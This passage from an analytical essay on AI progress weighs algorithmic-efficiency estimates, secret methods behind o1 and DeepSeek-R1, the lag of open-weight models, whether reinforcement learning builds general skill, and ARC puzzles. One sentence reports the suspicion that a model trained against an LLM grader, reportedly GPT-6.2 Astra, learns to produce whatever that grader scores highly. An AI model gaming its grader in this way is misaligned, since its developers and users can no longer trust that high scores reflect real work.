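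Together, the two changes produced a gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 times over six years. If the separate gains of 3.7 and 12 times were independent, they would multiply to about 44 times, so they overlap, as the components did in the ablations.

Patel and Han warn against applying the ratio to large models. Careful filtering helps a small model a lot because its capacity is limited, but a large model can absorb lower-quality text and needs more text than a strict filter leaves. They also think that research on models helped mainly by stopping large runs from breaking down, which does not show up as efficiency in a small run. Their tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions in English, for which well-filtered web text is more useful training data than code or scientific papers.

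Their result supports the case for new methods only if better data counts as a method. Filtering data is a method by any reasonable definition, but collecting more text is part of scaling. UltraFineWeb is both better filtered and far larger than OpenWebText, and the experiment does not separate the effect of filtering from the effect of size.

Nobody has measured a yearly rate of improvement for post-training, because companies seldom disclose how much compute it takes. Epoch AI lists some single estimates, including gains of 5 to 30 times for individual techniques and about 10 times for the first reasoning models on mathematics and science tests. Anthropic has given an informal figure of a threefold gain per year without explaining it. Ho's own guess for all training methods together is a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho is uneasy even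 with that guess, because it implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two transformers released about six years apart that do not look so different.

How much of the progress comes from compute depends on how these rates compare with the growth of compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the most compute-intensive models grows by a factor of about 5 each year. The last column gives compute's share of the combined growth, on a logarithmic scale, if compute grows at that pace.

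| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain from methods | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | public recipes and data, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 78% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | selected pretraining methods, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 68% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining, judged by loss, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | mostly pretraining, judged by test scores | about 6 | 47% |
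| Epoch AI | all training, an informed guess | about 10 | 41% |
| MIRI | catching up, with post-training, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 28–37% |

Neither contribution is negligible in any of these estimates. The shares also treat compute and methods as separable, but the gains from some methods depend on scale, so some of the progress the table credits to methods would disappear if compute stopped growing. Ho notes that capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause. Methods, broadly defined to include data, therefore probably accounted for a larger share of progress that year than in the decade before.

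## Does progress depend on methods that the companies have not published?

By the estimates above, better methods account for somewhere between a fifth and nearly three quarters of AI progress. The methods claim adds that companies keep many of these methods secret. That could mean any of the following:

- AI companies use methods that they have not published.
- Those unpublished methods explain a large share of recent gains.
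- Future gains rest on breakthroughs that the companies have already made but not disclosed.

An admission or a leak is enough to show that a company has secret methods. To show that those methods explain a large share of its gains, someone would have to compare two models trained with the same compute, one using the company's recipe and the other using the best public recipe. Outsiders can't do that, so they look at how well developers who publish their work keep up with the company.

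The claim that a company already holds its next breakthrough is hard to refute because outsiders can't tell whether the company has one. Believers can credit the hidden breakthrough if the next model is much better, or say that the company is still holding back if it isn't. Proving the claim would take a dated record of the discovery, made before the product that used it.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

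The best-documented example of an unpublished method is the one behind o1, which OpenAI previewed on 12 September 2024. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering, and that scores rose both with more of this training and with more time to think. It reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt on the 2024 exams of AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI did not disclose the training data, the algorithm or the size of the model. It also hid o1's raw chains of reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

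On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1's parameters with a paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, on how it had trained the model. The central experiment was a first version called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took its pretrained model V3 and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. For each problem the model wrote a group of attempts, and a simple program rewarded those that had the right final answer and followed the required format. The training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

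advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of an attempt. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, so the method needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

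During training, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew longer and began to include checks of earlier steps, but they were hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand readable examples and then ran the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions. DeepSeek then started again from V3, fine-tuned it on these solutions and 200,000 examples of other tasks, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

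| Test | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 49.2% | 48.9% |

DeepSeek took the o1 figures from OpenAI's reports, so the two companies did not test under identical conditions. The differences are small except in science.

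The case also gives a rough idea of how much a once-secret method can contribute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, V3 scores 133 and the May 2025 version of R1 scores 142, although Epoch AI estimates that R1 used only about a fifth more training compute. The nine-point gap equals nearly eight months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Some of the gain comes from the much larger amount of compute R1 uses on each answer. Epoch AI finds it similarly hard to separate these effects across the industry, because heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within a few months of one another.

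### How long did the secret last?

DeepSeek published a working recipe with its R1 model 130 days after OpenAI previewed o1. OpenAI had probably known the method for much longer. In November 2023, Reuters reported that some people at OpenAI saw a project called Q* as a possible breakthrough. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, which the press later identified as o1. If those reports were right, OpenAI was ahead of R1 by at least fourteen months, about ten of them before the preview.

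Much of what DeepSeek needed was already public. DeepSeek had published the group-comparison algorithm in February 2024, and that November *Tulu 3* described rewards from automatic checks. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published a similar recipe for its Kimi k1.5 model in the same week as R1. Rivals learned from the preview mainly that the approach worked well enough to be worth a large investment.

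Open-weight developers took longer to match GPT-4, whose method OpenAI also kept secret. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that more than a year passed before an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, matched it on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Part of the reason may be the amount of computing required. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about six times as much as V3, so a rival needed a very large training run as well as the method. DeepSeek, by contrast, could add reasoning to a model it already had.

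R1 was also closer to o1 on tests than in practical use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the open-weight models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's fortune. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but the claim is a fair warning that models with equal test scores may not be equally useful.

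DeepSeek's paper left out some details too. In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried the basic algorithm on a 32-billion-parameter model and reached 30% on AIME, compared with the 47% that DeepSeek had reported for a model of that size. The team reached 50% after adding several techniques of its own. The 17-point gap between the team's first result and DeepSeek's suggests that small practical choices, which companies can easily leave out of a paper, matter a lot even when the main idea is public.

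OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation, meaning that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data included answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers could have made V3 a better starting point, but they don't explain the rise from 15.6% to 71.0%, which came during reinforcement learning on V3's own attempts.

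### How far behind are open-weight models?

If secret methods gave companies a large and lasting advantage, open-weight developers should fall steadily further behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these developers had trailed by an average of four months since January, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. This small increase gives little support to the idea that the leading companies have methods nobody else can match.

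The four-month lag depends on a lenient definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated the index many times, and it counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have a higher central estimate, the lag was six months.

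A lag of six months fits the other figures better. Epoch also found an average gap of 8 index points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). That puts it five to eight months behind closed models.

The lag also varies with the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

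All these lags compare models, and a lag in methods could be shorter or longer. One reason is distillation, which lets a developer copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers, without learning how its maker produced that ability. Direct reinforcement learning had brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 47% on AIME, but the same model reached 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on R1's outputs. An open-weight developer that distils a closed model can therefore stay close behind while knowing little about the closed company's methods, but it may have trouble ever overtaking that company.

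Benchmark tuning also makes the lag look too short. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Closed companies sometimes withhold their best models, so the comparison can leave out the most capable ones.

Unequal compute can make unpublished methods look more important than they are. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, about eleven times as much, and GPT-5 scores less than two points higher. OpenAI reached that level almost six months earlier, but its extra compute could explain the lead without any secret method. If Moonshot used no distillation, its published methods may even have been more efficient than OpenAI's were in 2025. With distillation,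 the comparison would be much weaker evidence, because the compute used to train the teacher model should also count.

The short lag is still good evidence against the claim that secret ideas have put the leading companies years ahead. But it can't show how much of a closed model's performance comes from secret methods, because distillation and compute affect the lag in opposite directions and by unknown amounts.

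### What the companies disclosed in 2026

OpenAI does not name the methods behind the steep fall in its pretraining loss in 2026. It credits the fall mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation, though it says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. Since OpenAI gives compute part of the credit, a return to larger training runs could account for much of the fall. Transformer reported in late 2025 that researchers at Epoch expected such a return, predicting that GPT-6 would use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

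The evidence about Anthropic is better because an outside organisation, METR, saw some of its secrets. Over eleven weeks METR examined internal benchmark scores, records of algorithmic efficiency and figures on training compute, and interviewed about 15 staff. The published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), has most of the evidence that METR found most informative blacked out. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the decision in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and risked showing others how to go faster.

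This shows that Anthropic has unpublished information that it considers valuable to competitors. A company might exaggerate the worth of its secrets, and METR could not block the redactions. But METR had seen the hidden evidence and disclosed that its conclusions relied heavily on it.

Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. Better methods are an obvious alternative explanation. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes elsewhere, a METR employee writes that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the acceleration.

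METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though it is unsure. This explanation is compatible with better methods, because AI presumably speeds up progress by helping staff find and test them. It points more to many improvements arriving faster than to a single hidden breakthrough. It also covers only the increase in pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, most of the extra 0.9 could be as little as 0.45 or so, which is about a quarter of current progress. The rest of current progress could still come from compute growing at its usual rate.

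OpenAI says automation played a smaller role in its progress than METR says it played in Anthropic's. Both could be right, because OpenAI was explaining a fall in pretraining loss, while METR was explaining a rise in the test scores of finished models. OpenAI was also describing its own work, whereas METR assessed Anthropic from outside but relied on data that Anthropic supplied.

### Guessing from the outside

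When companies publish so little, commentators tend to see their own theories confirmed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus called the model a genuine advance and felt vindicated. According to a passage that gleem quotes in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he believes that Astra explicitly creates and manipulates symbolic world models, which he has advocated for nearly a decade. Such models represent objects and rules explicitly, for example in a computer program, rather than implicitly in a network's parameters. Marcus reasonably wants to see more before going further.

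An ordinary transformer could produce the behaviour Marcus describes by writing a small program that simulates a puzzle and running it with the tools in its harness. OpenAI could also have trained the model to do this through reinforcement learning, or built a new component into the network. Only the new component would be a new architecture. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened without knowing how OpenAI built and trained Astra, so Astra's performance isn't yet evidence for or against Marcus's view that progress needs a different design.

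Rumours about hidden methods have been poor evidence. In December 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and was withholding it to generate training data and rewards for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described the account as illuminating, and it would have explained why Anthropic never released Opus. The following month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. Outsiders can't check either statement, though Amodei was in a position to know.

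### Could the next breakthrough already exist?

Progress could depend on unpublished methods, and it probably has before. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI had not disclosed the method that would produce its next big gain. Something similar is true, on a smaller scale, of Anthropic's unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR examined three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. According to Mowshowitz, including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the old pace, so some of the progress that the public will see next has already happened.

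In both cases the company was months ahead of what it had released, which is far too short a lead to explain progress over many years. Unpublished discoveries also lose their value as competitors make the same ones, so future gains would still depend on new research.

OpenAI's leaders seem to expect future progress to come from discoveries that they have not yet made. Pachocki thinks that AI could suddenly produce many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as OpenAI's models suddenly began to solve open problems in mathematics. Altman is betting on an architecture that no one has found yet. Neither would necessarily reveal a breakthrough if OpenAI had one, so their statements are weak evidence, but they do not support the idea that the company already has what it needs.

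Companies could make the claim testable by giving an auditor a sealed, dated description of a new method to open after the model's release. The auditor could then check whether the method came before the model, and retrain a small model without it to measure its effect. METR's work at Anthropic was more limited, since the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether in a few cases. If Anthropic had a breakthrough that it considered too sensitive to show METR, it would be missing from even the unredacted report.

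## Does reinforcement learning build general skill or only the tasks it trains?

The leading AI companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning and spend large sums on tasks for their models to practise. Sceptics take that spending as evidence that models surpass people only at tasks developers specifically trained them to do. Whether the spending supports that claim depends on what reinforcement learning changes in a model.

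### One training step

As in the training of DeepSeek's R1, the model writes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets an advantage that compares it with the rest of the group. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. The training program then moves the model's parameters in the direction

Σ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

x is the problem, yᵢ is one attempt, Aᵢ is its advantage, and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model writes that attempt. ∇ stands for the change in parameters that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. An attempt's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the step makes every token of a successful attempt a little more likely, including the useless ones. Over thousands of problems, helpful habits such as checking a calculation appear more often in successes than in failures,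 so training strengthens them, while its effects on irrelevant habits mostly cancel out.

The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so very hard problems are mostly wasted on it. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter, and several wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Even an occasional success may not be enough, since *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes examples that models fail to learn despite earning rewards on them.

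Reinforcement learning can also make a model narrower. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 20% of its attempts and by a geometric argument in 1%. About 85% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no geometric solution, so training mostly reinforces algebra. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, the geometric argument tends to become rarer as algebra becomes more likely. This doesn't hurt the model's performance on this problem, but it may on problems that only geometry can solve.

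### The argument from practice environments

A training environment is a simulated workplace where a model can take actions, with tasks and a program that grades the results. Barber and Denain's examples include copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg financial terminal. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee estimated that a faithful copy of a product like Slack costs around $300,000. Each task usually costs $200 to $2,000. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

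Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever, draws a sceptical conclusion from this market in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argues that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make all this practice pointless, or they won't, which means AGI is not imminent. People don't rehearse every program they might use, and he says they are valuable as workers "precisely because we don't need to build schleppy training loops" for every small part of a job.

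Patel illustrates this with a dinner conversation in which a biologist described looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel agrees, but says that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and that every job involves many such small judgements. He expects AGI within a decade or two, but argues that companies would not need to train skills in one by one if their models generalised as people do.

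### Does the training add anything new?

The best-known experimental support for the sceptics comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested whether trained models could solve problems that their starting models could not. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

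1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, while the trained model has a 90% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 5% on average and the trained model 54%. With ten attempts, the base model solves an average of 40% at least once and the trained model 60%. The base model overtakes the trained model at 18 attempts, and with 100 it solves 99% of the problems while the trained model is still at 60%.

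Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. The six test sets ranged from school word problems to AIME. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Models for coding and for mathematics with pictures showed much the same pattern. When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves, its single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256 fell.

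Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models had succeeded through lucky guesses, which is possible on AIME because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Blind guessing would find the answer to a given problem within 128 attempts about 12% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. The researchers read the reasoning behind the answers to problems that the models rarely solved, and found that the base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. The coding results showed the same crossover, and guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes all its tests.

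The finding about coverage is solid for these models. Yue and colleagues' further conclusion, that the training brings out no fundamentally new reasoning, is less secure. Part of their evidence is that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions to each. A language model also gives some probability to almost any text, so a solution is meaningfully "already in the base model" only if a feasible number of attempts would produce it. Whether they would depends heavily on how long the task is.

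Suppose training raises a model's reliability on each step of a task from 80% to 99%, and one wrong step ruins the result. On a 20-step task, the base model succeeds in 1.2% of attempts (0.8^20) and the trained model in 82%. Given 256 attempts, the base model would still have a 95% chance of at least one success, so the two models would have similar pass@256 scores. On a 100-step task, the base model would succeed about twice in ten billion attempts and the trained model 37% of the time. The same improvement per step would therefore look like a new ability on the long task, even though on the short task it seems only to make the model more reliable at something it could already do. Yue and colleagues tested mostly short problems, and they suggest that training over many turns of interaction might do better.

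### When reinforcement learning goes further

*ProRL* (2025), a paper from Nvidia researchers, is the best-known reply. It argues that longer, carefully controlled training can produce models that solve problems their starting models cannot solve in any number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had left this possibility open. They found that sampling more attempts per problem during training helped slightly, but the base model still did better when both models were allowed many attempts in testing.

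A later experiment supports both sides in part. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. Cai and colleagues then looked for problems that a model solved only after dozens of attempts or not at all. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a stronger teacher's solutions to about 20 of these problems before resuming reinforcement learning. With this method, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models.

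The ceiling therefore isn't fixed, but raising it took outside help in this experiment. That fits another result from Yue and colleagues, who found that a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested. The help in this experiment was small, however, and the gains appeared on test problems that the teacher had not solved for the model.

Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue (not the Yang Yue of the pass@k study) offer a way to reconcile the conflicting results in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data a commercial base model was trained on, so the researchers built their own 100-million-parameter model and pretrained it only on artificial arithmetic stories that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems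 of different lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score but never pass@128. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and also on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The largest gain was 42 points. The training has to target problems at the edge of what a model can do. Zhang and colleagues argue that studies like Yang Yue's found no new ability because those studies used mathematics and code that pretraining had already covered well.

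Their second experiment shows how much reinforcement learning depends on pretraining. They put the same arithmetic in an unfamiliar setting, such as teachers and schools instead of animals in zoos. When the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to it. When it made up 1%, all of it the simplest two-operation problems, reinforcement learning succeeded even on problems of 20 operations. The models were tiny and the data artificial, so the exact threshold may not apply to commercial models. But the result suggests that pretraining on a vast range of human writing gives reinforcement learning many more settings to build on.

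In several other experiments, models learned to combine skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model on problems made by joining two others raised its accuracy on chains of three from 46% to 74%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tested models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Trained models handled more numbers than they had practised with, and expressions with structures they had not seen, though some structures remained hard for them. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that agents mostly still used the same skills together after training as before. This is consistent with training mainly changing how a model selects and combines skills it already has.

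Combining learned skills has limits too. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that had learned to write simulations of bouncing objects could combine the techniques it had practised, but its score stayed near zero on cases that needed a different idea, such as paths that repeat perfectly. A sceptic can fairly say that inventing the idea is the hard part, though a defender can answer that much skilled work, and a good deal of research, consists of combining known methods over many steps.

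### From mathematics to other subjects

These experiments concern harder versions of the practised task, whereas the training claim is about different tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test of that claim. They trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter base model only on mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning and the other by fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions.

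| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Medical questions | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| Tasks needing little reasoning, average of four tests | 45.7% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

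Practice in mathematics appeared to make the model better at almost everything, provided that it learned from its own attempts. However, its planning score rose by more than 50 points under both methods, which suggests that the base model was failing to give usable answers and that either kind of training fixed this. Without the planning test, reinforcement learning raised scores in the other three reasoning subjects by an average of 9.5 points, compared with 26 in mathematics, so the skill did transfer, at a bit over a third of the direct effect. *X-Reasoner* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics in text form also improved a model's answers about images.

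Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported more discouraging results in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 open-weight models with the versions their developers had started from. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on the kinds of task covered by the reinforcement learning and fell by 3.2 points on others. Part of that drop comes from one outlier, a coding model that gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 elsewhere. They also trained three small models, each on 40,000 problems from a single field. Training on mathematics improved coding and vice versa, but neither improved performance in law, finance or medicine.

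The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Most of Hu and colleagues' starting models had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, so they had already made the easy gains that come from learning how to answer. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, scores on medical questions, where the studies overlap most, rose by only 2.6 points. Training on mathematics seems to help most in subjects that also require a chain of exact steps, and least in those that require knowledge and judgement.

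Neither study shows what happens on tasks with no clear score, such as writing a persuasive report or choosing a sensible research question. Hu and colleagues call legal and medical reasoning "unstructured", but their tests in those fields still have answer keys. Developers can extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a clear score by having another language model grade the attempts against a list of criteria, but the trained model may then learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly, as Mowshowitz suspects of GPT-6.2 Astra. A researcher told Barber and Denain that even in programming, many solutions pass the tests but only some are well designed.

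Scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, rose sixfold. Better pretraining and stronger harnesses also contributed to that rise, so we can't tell from it how much skill spread from checkable tasks. Experiments give fair support for transfer among checkable tasks, but little so far for transfer beyond them.

### From one environment to many

Patel's argument is about agents, and training them in a single environment helps them little in others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments and tested them in all five. The environments were a web shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. The two models gained about 51 and 41 points on average in the environment where they were trained, but only 3.3 and 3.4 points in the other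 four.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Practice with the search engine raised the larger model's web shop score by 18 points, because the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Practice in the grid world cut its web shop score from 29% to 10%. The grid world lists the permitted actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had learned to rely on this list.

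This is a very clear example of narrow learning. But companies train on many environments, and variety makes that kind of crutch less useful. In *Agent-World* (2026), increasing the number of training environments from none to 1,978 raised the average score on four outside tests of tool use from 18.4% to 38.5%. *EnvFactory* (2026) likewise found better results on unfamiliar tools as the number of environments grew from 50 to 85. Variety may even help across fields. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), practice on four kinds of programming exercise improved mathematics scores more than practice on a larger number of contest problems did.

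Both agent studies also found diminishing returns. In *Agent-World*, most of the sharp gains came within the first 500 environments, and the model still failed more than 60% of the time after training on nearly 2,000. All the tests involved calling software tools, as the training did, so they measure transfer only to fairly similar tasks.

### What does the need for practice prove?

Training on many tasks can give a model some competence at tasks outside the training set, so a company that buys thousands of environments may be buying general skill as well as particular skills. We can't tell from the purchases whether it is getting both. Direct practice helped more than ten times as much as transfer in Xi and colleagues' experiment, so a company that sells a spreadsheet assistant would pay for spreadsheet practice even if skills transferred moderately well. Patel also argues that a company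 close to automating AI research would not bother teaching its models to make slides, but such a company still has customers who want slides, and it needs their money to pay for the research.

People need training too. Doctors spend years on coursework and supervised practice, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. If people normally become broadly competent through a long education in many subjects, it is unfair to treat a machine's need for one as a defect.

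The sceptic's best answer is that models train on far more material than people do. Hu and colleagues trained each of their single-field models on 40,000 problems, with several attempts at each. A pupil who did 20 problems on each of 200 school days a year would take ten years to attempt each problem once. Each model had also already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Sutskever's complaint that models generalise much worse than people is about how much they learn from a given amount of training, so a higher test score doesn't answer it.

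For common skills, the ratio may not matter much commercially. A $300,000 replica of a popular program costs 30 cents per user if a million people benefit, because every copy of the model shares what one training run learned. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but his objection applies to skills that only one company or laboratory needs. At $200 each, a hundred practice tasks on one laboratory's slides would cost $20,000, plus computing power. A new colleague might learn the same skill from a few days of corrections. Written instructions might be enough to teach the model, but if they aren't, it would need to keep learning after release.

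The amount of practice each new environment requires would be a better test than the size of the market. If general skill is accumulating, a model trained in a thousand environments should need far fewer attempts to master the next one than a model trained in ten. Xi and colleagues found that a model trained first in the web shop scored slightly higher in the crafting game than one trained there from the start, at 82.5% against 80.9%, and its shop score barely fell. But a final score doesn't show how much practice the earlier training saved. AI companies could work that out from their training records, and outsiders would learn more from that figure than from the number of environments the companies buy.

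## Can models match people on tasks they were not trained for?

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a definition of intelligence that centres on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *On the Measure of Intelligence* distinguishes this efficiency from skill, which is how well a system performs a task. Developers can raise skill a great deal with more training data or by building knowledge of the task into the program, so a high score alone is weak evidence of intelligence. Efficiency is how much skill the system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge, on tasks unlike those it has practised. If a program needs a million games of chess to become as strong as a person who has played two thousand, it has the same skill but has learned far less efficiently.

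A sceptic who makes the training claim can therefore accept that models are enormously skilled. The dispute is over what models can do on tasks they were not trained for.

### How the ARC puzzles work

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to test this. As Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes, each puzzle demonstrates a hidden rule with two to six pairs of grids, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid to produce its partner. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells, in ten possible colours.

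Suppose the first grid contains a red square of nine cells, a blue L of four cells and two stray green cells, and its partner contains only the red square. In the second pair, a yellow bar of seven cells remains and two smaller shapes disappear. Given a third grid with five new shapes, most people would delete everything except the largest. The next puzzle has a different rule, such as moving every shape down as if it were falling. Chollet tried to make the puzzles require only knowledge that small children pick up, such as how to count and recognise objects.

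### o3 and its practice puzzles

GPT-4o solved about 5% of these puzzles in 2024. That December, ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reported that OpenAI's o3 had solved 75.7% of a set withheld from the public. With about 172 times as much computing power, it solved 87.5%.

OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on three quarters of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. Critics, including Marcus, objected that people do well without such practice. Chollet had published the training set for developers to use, and the test puzzles had different rules, so OpenAI had not cheated. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without the practice, so nobody could say how much the practice had helped. OpenAI released another version of o3 in April 2025 and told ARC Prize that it had not trained this one on any ARC puzzles. The new version scored 53%, but it also used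 less computing power, so the drop doesn't show how much the practice had helped.

A system can score well on ARC-AGI-1 after training only on ARC puzzles. Cognizant trained a 75-million-parameter model from scratch on ARC data, using a single chip for about four hours, and it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore poor evidence of general ability unless we also know how the system was prepared.

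### ARC-AGI-2, from 3% to over 90%

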